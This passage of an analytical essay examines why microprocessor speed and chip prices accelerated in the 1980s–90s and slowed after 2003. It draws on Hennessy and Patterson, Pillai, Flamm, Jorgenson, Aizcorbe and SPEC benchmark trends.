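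(1.52 / (1 + b))^n,

where b is the alternative growth rate, or baseline. With a baseline of 35 percent and 17 years, the result is 7.5. With 25 percent it is about 28, which they gave as 25.

Other published rates would serve as baselines too:

| Baseline growth | What it represents | Growth at that rate, 1986–2003 | Extra gain at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Faster transistors alone (Ekman and colleagues, for 1996–2004) | 22-fold | 56-fold |
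| 25% | The trend before the mid-1980s | 44-fold | 28-fold |
| 35% | Microprocessors relying on technology and better circuits | 164-fold | 7.5-fold |
| 40% | Faster clocks and larger caches (Gwennap) | 305-fold | 4-fold |

Processor speed grew about 1,230-fold from 1986 to 2003. On a logarithmic scale, the share of that growth left to attribute to architecture ranges from 56 percent with the lowest baseline to 20 percent with the highest.

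The 25 percent baseline shows how far processor performance departed from its earlier trend, but it is a poor guide to what manufacturing alone would have delivered. Hennessy and Patterson wrote that architecture had also contributed to the 25 percent growth of the industry's early decades. Gwennap's 40 percent overstates the contribution of manufacturing, because it counts larger caches as an effect of better manufacturing, and much of the rise in clock rates came from pipelining.

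The 35 percent baseline is the best of the four for judging architecture's contribution, because Hennessy and Patterson meant it to cover only technology and circuit design. But it assumes that manufacturing would have kept improving at its earlier pace. If manufacturing sped up, as the shift to two-year nodes in the 1990s suggests, the true baseline was higher and architecture contributed less than a 7.5-fold gain.

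### Designers or equipment makers?

Pillai argued that this is what happened. In Pillai's model, Intel's progress depends on companies such as Nikon and ASML, which build the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Each new generation of equipment makes smaller transistors. Performance m depends on the transistor size ℓ and the number of transistors T:

m = m₀ × T^α / ℓ

The model divides by ℓ because smaller transistors switch faster. The exponent α measures how well designers turn extra transistors into speed. In the model, keeping the chip's area the same is most profitable, so T grows as 1/ℓ² and performance grows as 1/ℓ^(1+2α).

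If α is 0.5, for example, halving the transistor size gives four times as many transistors, which doubles the speed, and faster switching doubles it again. Speed therefore grows at the rate at which transistors shrink, multiplied by (1 + 2α). The rate of shrinking depends on the equipment makers, and the multiplier depends on Intel's designers.

Pillai used the dates when Intel adopted new equipment to estimate how fast equipment makers were innovating. The average gap between adoptions fell from 4.35 years before 1990 to about two years in the 1990s, which implies that equipment makers were innovating 2.13 times as fast. The estimate of α rose from 0.53 to 0.78, which multiplies growth by 1.24. Pillai concluded that the acceleration was overwhelmingly due to faster innovation in equipment.

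The two factors in this result multiply to 2.64, but Intel's growth rate rose only 1.79-fold. Pillai suggested that Intel might have been slow to adopt new equipment in the early years, when memory makers used it first, so that the true rate of early innovation was lower than estimated. But a lower early rate would make the mismatch larger.

A more likely cause is the assumption that every step shrank transistors by the same proportion. By Pillai's own averages, each step reduced transistors to 0.6 of their previous size before 1990 and to 0.7 in the 1990s. The earlier steps were larger, though less frequent. Allowing for this, transistors shrank about 1.5 times as fast in the 1990s as before, on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.24 gives 1.86, close to the observed 1.79. Equipment remains the larger factor, but by much less than Pillai claimed.

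The estimates also rest on little data. Intel adopted new equipment only 14 times between 1971 and 2008, which gives 13 intervals across all three periods combined. The two values of α have standard errors of 0.18 and 0.10, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

Part of Pillai's disagreement with Hennessy and Patterson is about who gets credit for a gain. When a designer uses extra transistors to run two instructions at once, Hennessy and Patterson count the gain as architecture. Pillai credits the same gain to the equipment makers if the transistors arrived sooner and designers used them about as well as before. The designers' share rises only when they get more speed from each additional transistor.

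The timing suggests that architecture better explains the first and fastest part of the speed-up, though Intel's shorter equipment cycle can explain much of its acceleration in the 1990s. RISC processors were already improving by about 55 percent a year from 1986, before that cycle shortened. Growth in the speed of the fastest processors slowed after 1996, while new equipment was still arriving about every two years.

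Danowitz and colleagues estimated how fast old processors would run if manufacturers built them with newer technology. They compared technologies by the delay of an inverter, the simplest logic gate, when it drives four copies of itself. If that delay falls from 100 picoseconds to 25, an old design should run at four times its original clock rate. They assumed that the chip's cache would also grow by a factor of four for each doubling of the clock, so that the processor would spend the same share of its time waiting for memory.

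Faster gates and all other improvements contributed almost equally to the gain in processor speed since the 386 of 1985. Dividing a newer processor's total speed gain over the 386 by the gain in gate speed gives the contribution of the other improvements, which had reached about a hundredfold by 2012.

This remainder includes more than architecture. It also includes better compilers, which alone raised scores 18-fold on one later SPEC program running on the same Intel design, and whatever gains designers got from the extra transistors that manufacturing supplied. In the same data, performance at a fixed gate speed rose only as the 0.37 power of the transistor count, so a tenfold increase in transistors went with a 2.3-fold gain.

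The near-equal split also describes the total gain over a quarter of a century, and the database comparison begins with the 386. Because the comparison includes no earlier period, it can't show whether architecture or equipment makers set off the acceleration.

### Did simulation and compilers cause the speed-up?

RISC is one of the best cases for crediting design tools, because its inventors used computers to choose the design and to test it before they had a chip. At Berkeley, Patterson and Sequin began by measuring eight existing programs, four written in C and four in Pascal. They found that calling a procedure (a self-contained piece of a program) and returning from it was probably the most time-consuming operation. They also found that most of the simple variables were local, meaning that only one procedure used them.

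Because of those findings, each procedure in RISC I got its own set of registers, which overlapped with the set of the procedure that called it. The caller could pass data through the shared registers instead of memory. In the sorting program, calls and returns caused 696,000 words of memory traffic on the VAX and 4,000 on the simulated RISC I.

The team had no hardware when it published these comparisons. A program traced what the VAX did, and a simulator counted what RISC I would do. Student designers used circuit simulations to estimate the length of a tick: 100 nanoseconds to read a register, 200 to add and 100 to store the result. Patterson and Sequin warned that their results were estimates from simulations of only two programs.

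*MIPS* (1982), by Hennessy, Jouppi and colleagues at Stanford, describes a processor that relied more heavily on software. It lacked the circuits that most pipelined processors use to make an instruction wait for a result that is not ready. Instead, a program called a reorganiser rearranged the instructions in advance so that none ran before the results it needed were ready. Where it could find no useful instruction to fill a gap, it inserted one that did nothing. The team estimated the processor's speed with a software simulator.

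Hennessy and colleagues found that rearranging code to fill the gaps improved performance by 5 to 10 percent compared with code that waited, and that a separate method for branches saved 10 to 20 percent of their time and space. These were one-time gains, about as large as two or three months of growth at 52 percent a year. The greater benefit was indirect, because leaving out the waiting circuits made the chip simpler and faster.

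The Berkeley design relied less on compilers. Patterson and Sequin thought it unreasonable to expect sophisticated optimisation from commercial compilers in the near future, so they used the overlapping registers partly to avoid needing it. A simple optimiser written by students cut the share of do-nothing instructions from about 18 percent to 8 percent.

Compilers mattered more in other ways. A machine with only simple instructions is tedious to program by hand, so RISC made commercial sense only once most programmers used high-level languages. If compilers improved at the rate Gwennap reported for x86, 5 to 10 percent a year, they would have made programs 2.3 to 5 times faster over 17 years. But most of this gain is not evidence for the feedback argument, because a better compiler speeds up programs on a finished chip and helps design the next one only when architects use it to test their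 ideas.

Simulation fits the argument better, and it did come before the speed-up, but it is doubtful that the gain would have failed without it. *The CLIPPER Processor Instruction Set Architecture and Implementation* traces simple instruction sets back to the Control Data 6600 and related machines, and then to IBM's experimental 801 computer. Patterson and Sequin dated the 6600 to 1964 and traced their own way of handling branches to a computer of 1952. Engineers had built fast machines on these principles long before the Berkeley and Stanford projects.

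By the 1980s, a whole processor of this kind fitted on one chip and could find buyers. RISC also reduced the need for design tools. Patterson and Sequin expected a simpler processor to take less time to design and to contain fewer errors, which is one reason a university class could attempt to design one.

Simulation let small groups compare ideas cheaply and estimate their performance, though the results did not convince everyone. The Chip Letter's *RISC on a Chip* describes how members of Digital's VAX team rejected the case for RISC in 1980, largely because no real hardware supported it. Simulation probably brought RISC forward by some years and made it less risky to try. On this evidence, simulation allowed the speed-up, which was caused by the designs themselves, the supply of transistors and the opening of the market.

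The early papers are less informative about the processors of the 1990s. A chip that runs several instructions at once and out of order is much harder to analyse by hand than RISC I was, and Hennessy and Patterson listed simulation among the basic tools of their approach to design. Later designers may have depended on it completely. Even so, the growth rate fell, contrary to the feedback argument. Designers in 2003 could run their simulations on computers more than ten times as fast as those of 1996, yet processor speed was growing more slowly than it had before 1996.

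## The 1990s: new chip generations every two years and faster price falls

Other chipmakers, like Intel, adopted new equipment more often in the 1990s. The chip industry introduced a new process node about every three years from the 1970s until the mid-1990s, and about every two years after that. Chip prices began to fall much faster around the same time. The quality-adjusted price of microprocessors halved about every two years from 1988 to 1994, and then about every eight months until 2001.

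More frequent nodes make transistors cheaper sooner, but the calculated effect of a node on cost is much smaller than the fall in prices.

### What a new node does to cost

Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, based the calculation on an identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area × silicon area per transistor

The area includes only chips that work. Suppose a manufacturer spends $4 to process a square centimetre of good silicon that holds 4 million transistors. Each transistor then costs a ten-thousandth of a cent. The number of transistors per chip, which is the subject of Moore's law, doesn't affect this figure, because a chip with twice as many transistors of the same size takes up twice as much silicon.

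A new node halves the area per transistor but raises the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon. Manufacturers have occasionally brought that cost back down by moving to larger wafers. Flamm cited an estimate that the cost per area of all silicon processed rose by 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998. Because the share of working chips was also rising, he treated the cost per area of silicon that yielded working chips as constant.

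On that assumption, halving the area every three years multiplies the cost of a transistor by 0.5^(1/3), or 0.79, each year, a fall of 21 percent. With a new node every two years, the multiplier is 0.5^(1/2), or 0.71, and the annual fall is 29 percent.

| Assumption | Annual fall in cost, three-year nodes | Annual fall in cost, two-year nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor halves at each node | 21% | 29% |
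| The same, but processing cost per good area rises 5.5% a year | 16% | 25% |
| Area falls to 35% at each node, as in DRAM | 30% | 41% |

The last row accounts for design improvements. Each generation of DRAM held four times as many bits as the one before, so halving the area per bit would have doubled the chip's size. Chips grew only about 1.4-fold, because engineers built memory cells in three dimensions and added layers of wiring. The area per bit therefore fell to about 35 percent of its previous value.

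The resulting 30 percent a year matches the average fall in DRAM prices from 1974 to 1995, partly because Flamm based the allowance for cleverness on DRAM itself. DRAM prices fell by about 40 percent a year from 1975 to 1985 but by only 20 percent a year from 1985 to 1994. Nodes arrived about every three years throughout, so the pace of price declines could change without any change in the technology cycle.

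In the late 1990s the prices of both DRAM and Intel's microprocessors fell by more than 60 percent a year. Flamm concluded that new chip generations every two years might raise the long-run rate of price decline from 30 percent a year to a little over 40, and that the rest of the decline had to come from temporary causes. He suggested swings in demand, stiffer competition, shorter product lives and the move of some products to more advanced manufacturing.

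### Jorgenson's explanation and the test for breaks

Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, gave the shorter cycle a much larger role, tracing the faster price falls to a shift from three-year to two-year cycles in 1995. He attributed the shift to growing competition between chip makers. In his account, cheaper chips lowered computer prices, and businesses then bought far more computers. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, a plainer version of the argument in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that computer prices fell 15.8 percent a year from 1990 to 1995 and 32.1 percent a year from 1995 to 1999.

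In Jorgenson's index, microprocessor prices fell by more than 90 percent a year around the time of the shift. That is faster than any plausible technology cycle could lower prices through cheaper transistors alone. Jorgenson acknowledged that no existing economic model of the chip market explained why the cycle had shortened.

*Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2008) tested statistically for the acceleration, which economists had previously judged by looking at charts. It used Federal Reserve price indexes, which follow the prices of individual chips, and extended them backwards with older series. The data covered microprocessors quarterly from 1987 to 2004, and DRAM quarterly and all integrated circuits annually from 1975 to 2004.

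| Annual fall in quality-adjusted price | 1988–94 | 1994–2001 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 30% | 63% | 40% |
| DRAM | 23% | 48% | 11% |
| All integrated circuits | 19% | 47% | 28% |

The test works on the change in the logarithm of the price, Δ ln p, from one period to the next:

Δ ln p = a + b × D + error

D is 0 before a possible break date and 1 after it, so b measures how much the average growth rate changed at that date. The researcher fits the equation for every possible date. Across so many dates, some values of b will be large by chance, so the threshold for calling one a real break must be higher than for a single date chosen in advance.

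A series may also break more than once, so Aizcorbe and colleagues used a procedure that the econometricians Bai and Perron designed for an unknown number of breaks. They allowed at most two. The procedure first compares having no breaks with having one or two. If there is at least one, it finds the date that fits best and then checks whether a second break improves the fit by more than chance would.

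| Series | First test (5% threshold: 8.0) | First break | Second test (5% threshold: 10.1) | Second break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 40.3 | Spring 1994 | 15.8 | Late 2001 |
| DRAM | 8.6 | Late 1995 | 9.4 | Late 2001, at the 10% level only |
| All integrated circuits | 7.4 | 1995, at the 10% level only | 7.3 | None |

The microprocessor result is strong, with a first statistic five times the threshold. The DRAM result is weaker because gluts and shortages cause price swings that make it hard to detect a change in the underlying trend. DRAM prices fell steeply from late 1995 to mid-1998, after manufacturers had added a lot of capacity, and then held nearly steady until late 2000. The broad index also includes many other kinds of chip, whose prices behaved differently.

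The breaks in 2001 are estimated with only three years of later data. Byrne and colleagues found that Intel began to leave its posted prices unchanged for longer in the 2000s, which may also have made indexes of this kind less reliable.

### Markup, cost and quality

A break in prices shows that something changed, but not what. Aizcorbe and colleagues split each price into three parts:

quality-adjusted price = markup × cost per transistor ÷ other quality

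"Other quality" is any improvement in the chip beyond having more transistors. Nobody can observe it directly, so it is a residual that also includes errors in the other terms.

They calculated markups from company accounts. If profit is half of revenue, for example, the price is twice the cost and the markup is 2. For cost per transistor, they divided a company's operating costs by the number of transistors it had shipped in the relevant chips. They used Intel for microprocessors and the American company Micron for DRAM.

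| Microprocessors, annual change | 1988–94 | 1994–2001 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted price | −30.0% | −63.1% | −40.5% |
| Markup | +2.8% | −5.3% | +11.2% |
| Cost per transistor | −32.1% | −34.7% | −25.5% |
| Other quality, calculated from the rows above | about 0 | +68% | +39% |

The rows combine by multiplication, so the annual price multiplier from 1994 to 2001 was 0.947 × 0.653 / 1.68, or 0.37, a fall of 63 percent a year.

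Intel's cost per transistor fell only slightly faster after 1994 than before. On a logarithmic scale, this change accounts for about 6 percent of the faster fall in prices. The change in markup accounts for another 13 percent, and the remaining 81 percent is unexplained.

Some of that residual was real technical progress. Aizcorbe and colleagues pointed to cache memory and faster buses, the links between a processor and the rest of the computer. But they thought buyers had also become willing to pay more for speed as the Internet, graphics and more complex operating systems spread. When buyers will pay more for a given improvement, measured quality rises without any change in the chip. The residual is therefore an upper limit on the contribution of better processor design, unless errors elsewhere hid some of that contribution.

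DRAM is simpler because a chip's main quality is the number of bits it stores, which is proportional to its transistor count. The residual was close to zero before and after 1995. DRAM prices fell 15 percent a year in 1990–95 and 54 percent a year in 1995–2001, while Micron's cost per transistor fell 25 percent a year in the first period and 45 percent in the second. Micron's markup rose 14.5 percent a year in the first period and fell at about the same rate in the second. On a logarithmic scale, the changes in cost and markup trends each explain about half of the acceleration in the price decline.

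Neither company's costs follow the identity closely. A move from three-year to two-year nodes should speed up the fall in cost by about 8 percentage points, but Intel's fall sped up by less than 3 points and Micron's by 20. The cost figures are averages over all of a company's operating costs, including research, so they also change with sales volume and product mix, which makes them a poor measure of the shorter cycle's effect.

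*Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* (Aizcorbe, 2005) examined Intel more closely, using industry estimates of the price and manufacturing cost of individual chips. A new Intel processor typically sold for $600 to $1,000, and its price had fallen below $100 by the time it left the market. Once production had settled down, the processor cost only about $50 to $100 to make, so falling manufacturing costs explain little of the price drop over a chip's life.

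From 1993 to 1999, Aizcorbe's index of Intel prices fell by an average of 24.4 percent a quarter. The average price of a chip fell by only 2.1 percent a quarter, because expensive new models kept replacing cheap old ones. She counted the 22.3-point difference as improved quality. Manufacturing cost per chip rose by 3.7 percent a quarter, but a shrinking markup offset the increase.

The index fell by 17.1 percent per quarter before 1996 and by 29.3 percent per quarter afterwards. Aizcorbe attributed virtually all of this acceleration to quality, but in her figures quality accounts for 9 of the 12 percentage points and a slower rise in cost per chip accounts for the other 3. Markups fell at the same rate in both periods, so they explain none of the acceleration. Her data begin in 1993, when Intel's markups were already falling. The comparison by Aizcorbe and colleagues starts in 1988 and includes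 years in which Intel's markup rose, which helps explain why markups play a larger role in its results.

Her measure of quality depends on Intel's pricing as well as its engineering. Chips of different speeds often come from the same wafer and cost the same to make. Intel tested them and charged more for the faster ones, and the index counts that price difference as a difference in quality. Buyers did get a faster chip, but the price gap reflects what Intel could charge for speed.

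Jorgenson's explanation is therefore only partly right. The shorter cycle made transistors cheaper and gave designers more of them to use, but most of the acceleration in microprocessor price declines did not come from cheaper transistors.

### Did progress slow in 2001?

Jorgenson warned in 2001 that the fast price falls might be temporary, because they depended on the two-year cycle of new chip generations. Price falls did slow that year, but the two-year cycle continued.

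Aizcorbe and colleagues found no technical slowdown to match the change in prices. New nodes kept arriving about every two years until at least 2005. Intel also gave them its production cost per transistor for high-volume chips made with its most advanced processes, and this cost fell by a fairly steady 35 percent a year from 1995 to 2005. The slower fall in the company-wide figure after 2001 therefore probably came from changes in scale and product mix. Intel's series starts in 1995, so it cannot show whether costs began to fall faster in 1994.

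Rising markups explain another part of the price slowdown, but how much depends on when the fast period is taken to end. If it ends in 2000 instead of 2001, the swing in Intel's markup is small and cost per transistor is the main factor.

This evidence is convincing for manufacturing, but less so for microprocessors as a whole. Aizcorbe and colleagues added up the contributions in percentage points, and the residual, which covers other quality, was nearly the same before and after 2001, at −25.0 and −23.4. But the same number of points represents less improvement when the price is falling more slowly overall. Converted to growth rates, other quality rose by 68 percent a year before 2001 and by 39 percent afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, that drop accounts for almost 40 percent of the price slowdown. It also fits the SPEC scores of Intel's desktop processors, which rose much more slowly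 after 2000 even though transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper on schedule.

Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, later argued that chip technology had continued to advance rapidly.

### When did the cycle shorten?

Researchers agree that the technology cycle became shorter in the 1990s, but their dates for the change range from 1993 to 1998. Jorgenson took the date 1995 from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry's shared forecast of the technology it would need. The 2005 edition moved the date to 1998, after chip producers supplied new information. If 1998 is right, microprocessor prices began falling faster about four years before the technology cycle shortened.

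Aizcorbe and colleagues distrusted the road map's dates because its committee did not explain how it had reached them. They used a list of the years in which manufacturers first produced chips in volume with each new generation of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Over any period, the length of a cycle is

years × ln 0.7 / ln(final feature size / initial feature size).

Between 1969 and 1993, the smallest features on chips shrank from 10,000 to 600 nanometres, which is equivalent to a 30 percent cut every 3.0 years. Between 1993 and 2005, they shrank to 65 nanometres, or a 30 percent cut every 1.9 years. Intel's own launch dates gave almost the same result, with the pace changing in 1994.

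The same list fits other dates nearly as well:

| Assumed year of change | Average cycle from 1969 to that year | Average cycle from that year to 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 1993 | 3.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 1995 | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 1997 | 2.7 years | 2.1 years |

The speed-up appears whichever date is chosen for it, but we cannot tell from the data when it happened. Progress was uneven in the early 1990s, with features shrinking by only 25 percent between 1990 and 1993, from 800 to 600 nanometres, and then by 42 percent in the next two years, to 350. Dating the change to 1993 puts the small step before it and the large one after it.

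Part of the dispute comes from how people label the generations. The American road map of 1992 dated the 500-nanometre generation to 1992 and the 350-nanometre one to 1995, an ordinary three-year interval. On that schedule, the first short interval ran from 1995 to 1997, when the 250-nanometre generation arrived a year early. Flamm found the case for the mid-1990s more persuasive than the case for 1998.

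In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, Flamm (2004) had earlier doubted whether the density of memory chips began to grow faster at all. He calculated that the number of bits per area of DRAM grew by 42 percent a year from 1976 to 1994 but by only 37 percent a year from 1996 to 1999, when two-year nodes should have made it grow faster. He warned that the data might not include the most advanced manufacturing. The density of Intel's Pentium processors, by contrast, grew by about 54 percent a year, at least as fast as two-year nodes would imply.

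Transistor density could grow faster without much change in Moore's law itself. According to the industry, quadrupling the number of transistors per chip every three years, when new nodes also came every three years, had required ever larger chips, and by the mid-1990s their size was adding substantially to costs. Two-year nodes let manufacturers keep up the growth in transistors per chip without enlarging the chips so much. Aizcorbe and colleagues found that the number of transistors per microprocessor grew no faster in 1994–98 than in 1990–94.

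### Why the industry moved faster

A new chip generation needs lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, etching equipment and many other technologies to be ready at the same time. By the 1990s, separate companies supplied most of these. A supplier that finished a year early gained little if the others were late, so a shared schedule could speed up all of them.

American chip makers founded a research consortium called SEMATECH in 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The Defense Department paid half of the consortium's $200 million annual budget. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how SEMATECH's planning workshops grew into a road map for the whole American industry. In 1991 a workshop set up by a presidential committee proposed reaching 120-nanometre features by 2000, about one generation ahead of forecasts. Companies thought this was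 possible but questioned whether it would be profitable. Gordon Moore then chaired the group that produced the first industry-wide road map in 1992. About 200 engineers and scientists took part.

SEMATECH adopted a plan in the same year to shorten the time between generations. Flamm later credited this coordination with speeding up the industry for more than a decade. The sequence of events gives only partial support to this view:

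- The road maps of 1992 and 1994 still planned a new node every three years.
- The 250-nanometre node arrived in 1997, a year ahead of the 1994 plan.
- The 1997 road map then planned the next node for two years later, in 1999.
- The 1999 road map expected a return to three years, but the 130-nanometre node arrived in 2001 anyway.

The published schedules followed the first acceleration and did not predict that it would last. They may still have helped by showing suppliers which problems to solve and convincing them that others would be ready. In his earlier work, Flamm thought it might be impossible to separate the effect of coordination from that of simply announcing a faster target. He also doubted that SEMATECH was the only cause, because Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers were pressuring American ones at the time.

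In a talk reproduced in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Bill Spencer, who co-wrote the history of the road maps, also said that the reason for choosing a two-year cycle was not obvious. His sense was that a group of companies had discussed it and decided it was possible and therefore desirable.

Intel had its own reason to speed up, because it had fallen behind the DRAM makers. It had left the DRAM business in 1985, and DRAM had been the product that drove its manufacturing technology. Flamm calculated that Intel was two years behind the DRAM makers in 1989, three years behind in 1991 and one year behind in 1995, and that it caught up in 1997. A company that is catching up can adopt nodes faster than the industry creates them. But the lithography dates that Aizcorbe and colleagues used put Intel only about a year behind in 1989 and 1991,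 which leaves much less room for catching up. Catching up also can't explain why the most advanced lithography itself arrived sooner, or why Intel kept to roughly two-year cycles from 1997 until 2014.

Competition reduced the prices Intel could charge, especially as its main rival, AMD, grew stronger. In Aizcorbe's data, Intel's margin over manufacturing cost fell from 88 percent of revenue in 1993 to 73 percent in 1999. The largest drops came in 1995 and 1996, when rivals were reportedly pressing Intel hard, and in 1998, when a recession in Asia weakened demand. Competition may also have pushed manufacturers to introduce nodes sooner, as Jorgenson argued, but falling margins alone cannot show that it did.

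Coordination and competition probably worked together. A manufacturer had little reason to pay for faster development unless it expected its rivals to do the same, and it could speed up only if its suppliers did too.

### Did simulation help?

Chip manufacturing uses different software from chip design. Technology computer-aided design, or TCAD, simulates the steps that build a transistor and predicts how it will behave. Other programs simulate how light forms a pattern on the wafer. Rejecting bad recipes on a computer means the factory makes fewer test wafers, and each test can take weeks. Simulation could therefore have shortened the technology cycle, and faster computers would have made simulation more useful.

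There is little evidence that simulation reduced the time and cost of chip development in the 1990s. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Modeling and Simulation* (2001) describes simulation as one of the few methods that can reduce development time and cost, and the 2009 edition repeats the claim in the same words. Specialists in the field had an interest in making this general claim, and neither edition's statement measures simulation's effect in the 1990s.

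According to *WG10 モデリング＆シミュレーション* (2008), a report by the Japanese electronics industry association JEITA, Japanese members proposed around 2000 that the road map include a target for the economic benefit of technology computer-aided design (TCAD). The proposal failed because no figures supported it. Japan began surveying users in 2002, when the two-year cycle was already well established.

Some of the history suggests simulation was not a priority when the cycle began to shorten. Spencer and Seidel report that the 1992 road map showed investment favouring manufacturing technology over design, testing, packaging and simulation software (TCAD). SEMATECH's board responded by starting work in the neglected areas in 1993. That work could have helped with the 250-nanometre node of 1997, but it came late for the 350-nanometre node of 1995.

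Lithography offers a more specific clue. The smallest feature that a machine can print is roughly

k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens accepts, and k is a constant that engineers find by experiment. In the same National Research Council volume, Spencer said that engineers had improved k by a factor of two since 1995, although nobody knew what determined it. A twofold improvement is worth about two nodes, since two cuts of 30 percent reduce a feature to 49 percent of its size. Spencer saw this as a victory for trial and error over theory. He did not list the methods involved, though, and some of them may have relied on computation.

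The timing of chip generations fits the feedback argument poorly. Cycles shortened once, from about three years to two, and then stopped shortening. They averaged 2.2 years from 1995 to 2001 and 2.1 years from 2001 to 2005, although the computers available for simulation had become many times faster. Flamm is right, though, that cheaper computers made modelling cheaper, and engineers may well have needed simulation to keep up a two-year pace as the work became harder.

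## After 2003: single-processor speed slows

Intel kept to its two-year cycle until 2014, but the speed of a single processor had stopped keeping pace about ten years earlier. In Hennessy and Patterson's series for the fastest machines, growth of 52 percent a year ends in 2003. In a later edition of their textbook, growth is about 23 percent a year from 2003 to 2011, 12 percent from 2011 to 2015 and 3.5 percent after that. The doubling time lengthened from 1.7 years to 3.3, then to 6 and then to 20.

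Flamm found a similar decline in Intel's desktop processors. SPEC's integer programs do things like compile code and search gene sequences, while its floating-point programs do heavier mathematics for tasks such as weather prediction.

| Period | Integer speed | Floating-point speed | Integer throughput (several copies at once) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% a year | 64% a year | 62% a year |
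| 2000–04 | 33% | 34% | 47% |
| 2005–16 | 17% | about 25% | about 25% |

Ten years of growth at 58 percent a year would make a processor 97 times as fast, while growth at 17 percent would make it almost five times as fast.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they cover different machines. Shape of Code includes all published integer results, not just those for the fastest machines or Intel's desktop chips, and finds lower rates, about 14 percent a year on both the 2000 and 2006 versions of SPEC. It dates the slowdown to around 2007, but the fall came earlier, since its rate was 26 percent on the 1995 version and only about 14 percent on the 2000 version.

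Speed scores can also reflect the use of several cores, the complete processors that share a chip. Some compilers can split a program across cores automatically, and Flamm noted that almost all speed results used this feature within months of the 2006 version's release. The effect on integer speed scores seems small. Flamm's estimates imply that, among Intel chips with the same architecture, clock rate and cache, doubling the number of cores raised integer speed by about 5 percent, floating-point speed by 14 percent and integer throughput by 75 percent.

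The measured pace also depends on the benchmark version. Wang and colleagues found that one program in the 2006 version, libquantum, had far more influence on the overall integer score than any other. SPEC left it out of the 2017 version. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, an 18-fold gain on one of 12 programs multiplies the score by 18^(1/12), or 1.27. Over ten years, that adds about 2.4 percent a year.

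None of these effects is large enough to produce the slowdown. Automatic use of several cores and the gains on libquantum would both have made growth after 2006 look faster than it was.

### Why clocks stalled

Until the early 2000s, a transistor's power use shrank along with its area. Each new manufacturing generation let clocks run about 40 percent faster and halved the power each transistor used. Around 2003 and 2004, smaller transistors stopped using proportionately less power, and chips with faster clocks produced more heat than affordable cooling could remove. Intel's top clock rate then stayed at or below about 4 gigahertz for more than a decade, and manufacturers used the additional transistors to add cores to each chip.

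According to Wang and colleagues, the average clock rate of the machines that companies submitted to SPEC rose only from 2.2 gigahertz for the 2000 version of the benchmark to 2.5 for the 2006 version and 2.6 for the 2017 version, while the average number of cores per machine rose from 2.4 to 8.3 and then to 16.5.

Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a share p of the work can be divided among n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

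1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 80 percent of a program's work can be split among cores, 4 cores make the program 2.5 times as fast and 16 cores make it 4 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 5 times as fast, because the remaining 20 percent still runs on one core. Rewriting software to use many cores is also expensive, and Flamm pointed out that companies had previously got faster programs just by buying new hardware.

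Heat eventually limited multicore chips also. Chips with many cores could not run all of them at full speed, and Flamm cited a projection that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to be switched off at any given time.

Growth in processor speed fell by more than half, even though smaller transistors kept arriving at the same pace. Byrne and colleagues calculated that Intel's technology cycle averaged 1.9 years in both 1994–2004 and 2004–14.

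The slowdown is also hard to reconcile with the feedback argument. Chip designers had better software than ever, running on better computers. Even at 17 percent a year, a desktop processor of 2014 was almost five times as fast as one of 2004, and it had more cores. Better tools probably helped designers get more work out of each clock tick, and growth might have been even slower without them. But the obstacle was heat, and better tools did not restore the earlier rate.

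### Has growth picked up since 2017?

Shape of Code's 2026 analysis estimates that integer speed grew 10.5 percent a year on the 2017 version of SPEC, doubling about every seven years, compared with 13.9 percent a year on the previous version. It also estimates that the average machine of 2025 was more than 100 times as fast as the average machine of 1992, with the first tenfold gain taking about ten years and the second about twenty.

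These figures still suggest that growth recovered somewhat from Hennessy and Patterson's 3.5 percent. At that rate, speed would have risen by only 32 percent between 2017 and 2025, compared with about 120 percent at 10.5 percent a year. The average machine can gain on the fastest for a while, but probably not by that much, so the fastest processors likely improved by more than 3.5 percent a year too. Hennessy and Patterson's 3.5 percent figure covered only a few years, when Intel's next process node was badly delayed.

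An earlier post, Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance*, looked for the source of the recent gains in 9,161 integer speed results from 2017 to 2024. Its fitted model is

score = constant for the processor family × (memory bandwidth)^0.72 × (clock rate)^0.2.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second. The highest bandwidth in the sample was 2.7 times the lowest, and in the model, a difference that large is associated with a doubling of the score. Clock rates varied by about as much, but that difference is associated with a score only about 22 percent higher.

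Faster memory probably did not cause all of that gain. New types of memory arrive with new processors, and the model's processor families are brand names such as Xeon Gold, which cover several generations of chip. Larger caches and better microarchitecture may therefore have caused some of the gain attributed to memory.

The sample is also weak evidence about personal computers, because about 99 percent of the results came from Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC lines, which are mainly for servers. All of the results came from x86 processors, so they can't show whether chips using the rival Arm instruction set, found in phones and in Apple's recent computers, have improved faster. For x86, the fitted rates are below even the 14 percent of the previous two versions. But a single trend line for all machines over eight years could hide a recent acceleration, or one among only the fastest machines.

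### Did chip prices keep falling?

Prices provide the main evidence against a slowdown. In the published version of their study, Byrne and colleagues estimated that microprocessor prices fell by 42 percent a year from 2009 to 2013, and Flamm noted that they found the same rate for 2000 to 2004. The official American index of microprocessor prices, by contrast, fell by about 50 percent a year in the late 1990s, by 11 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2011, and by only 3 percent a year from then until early 2015.

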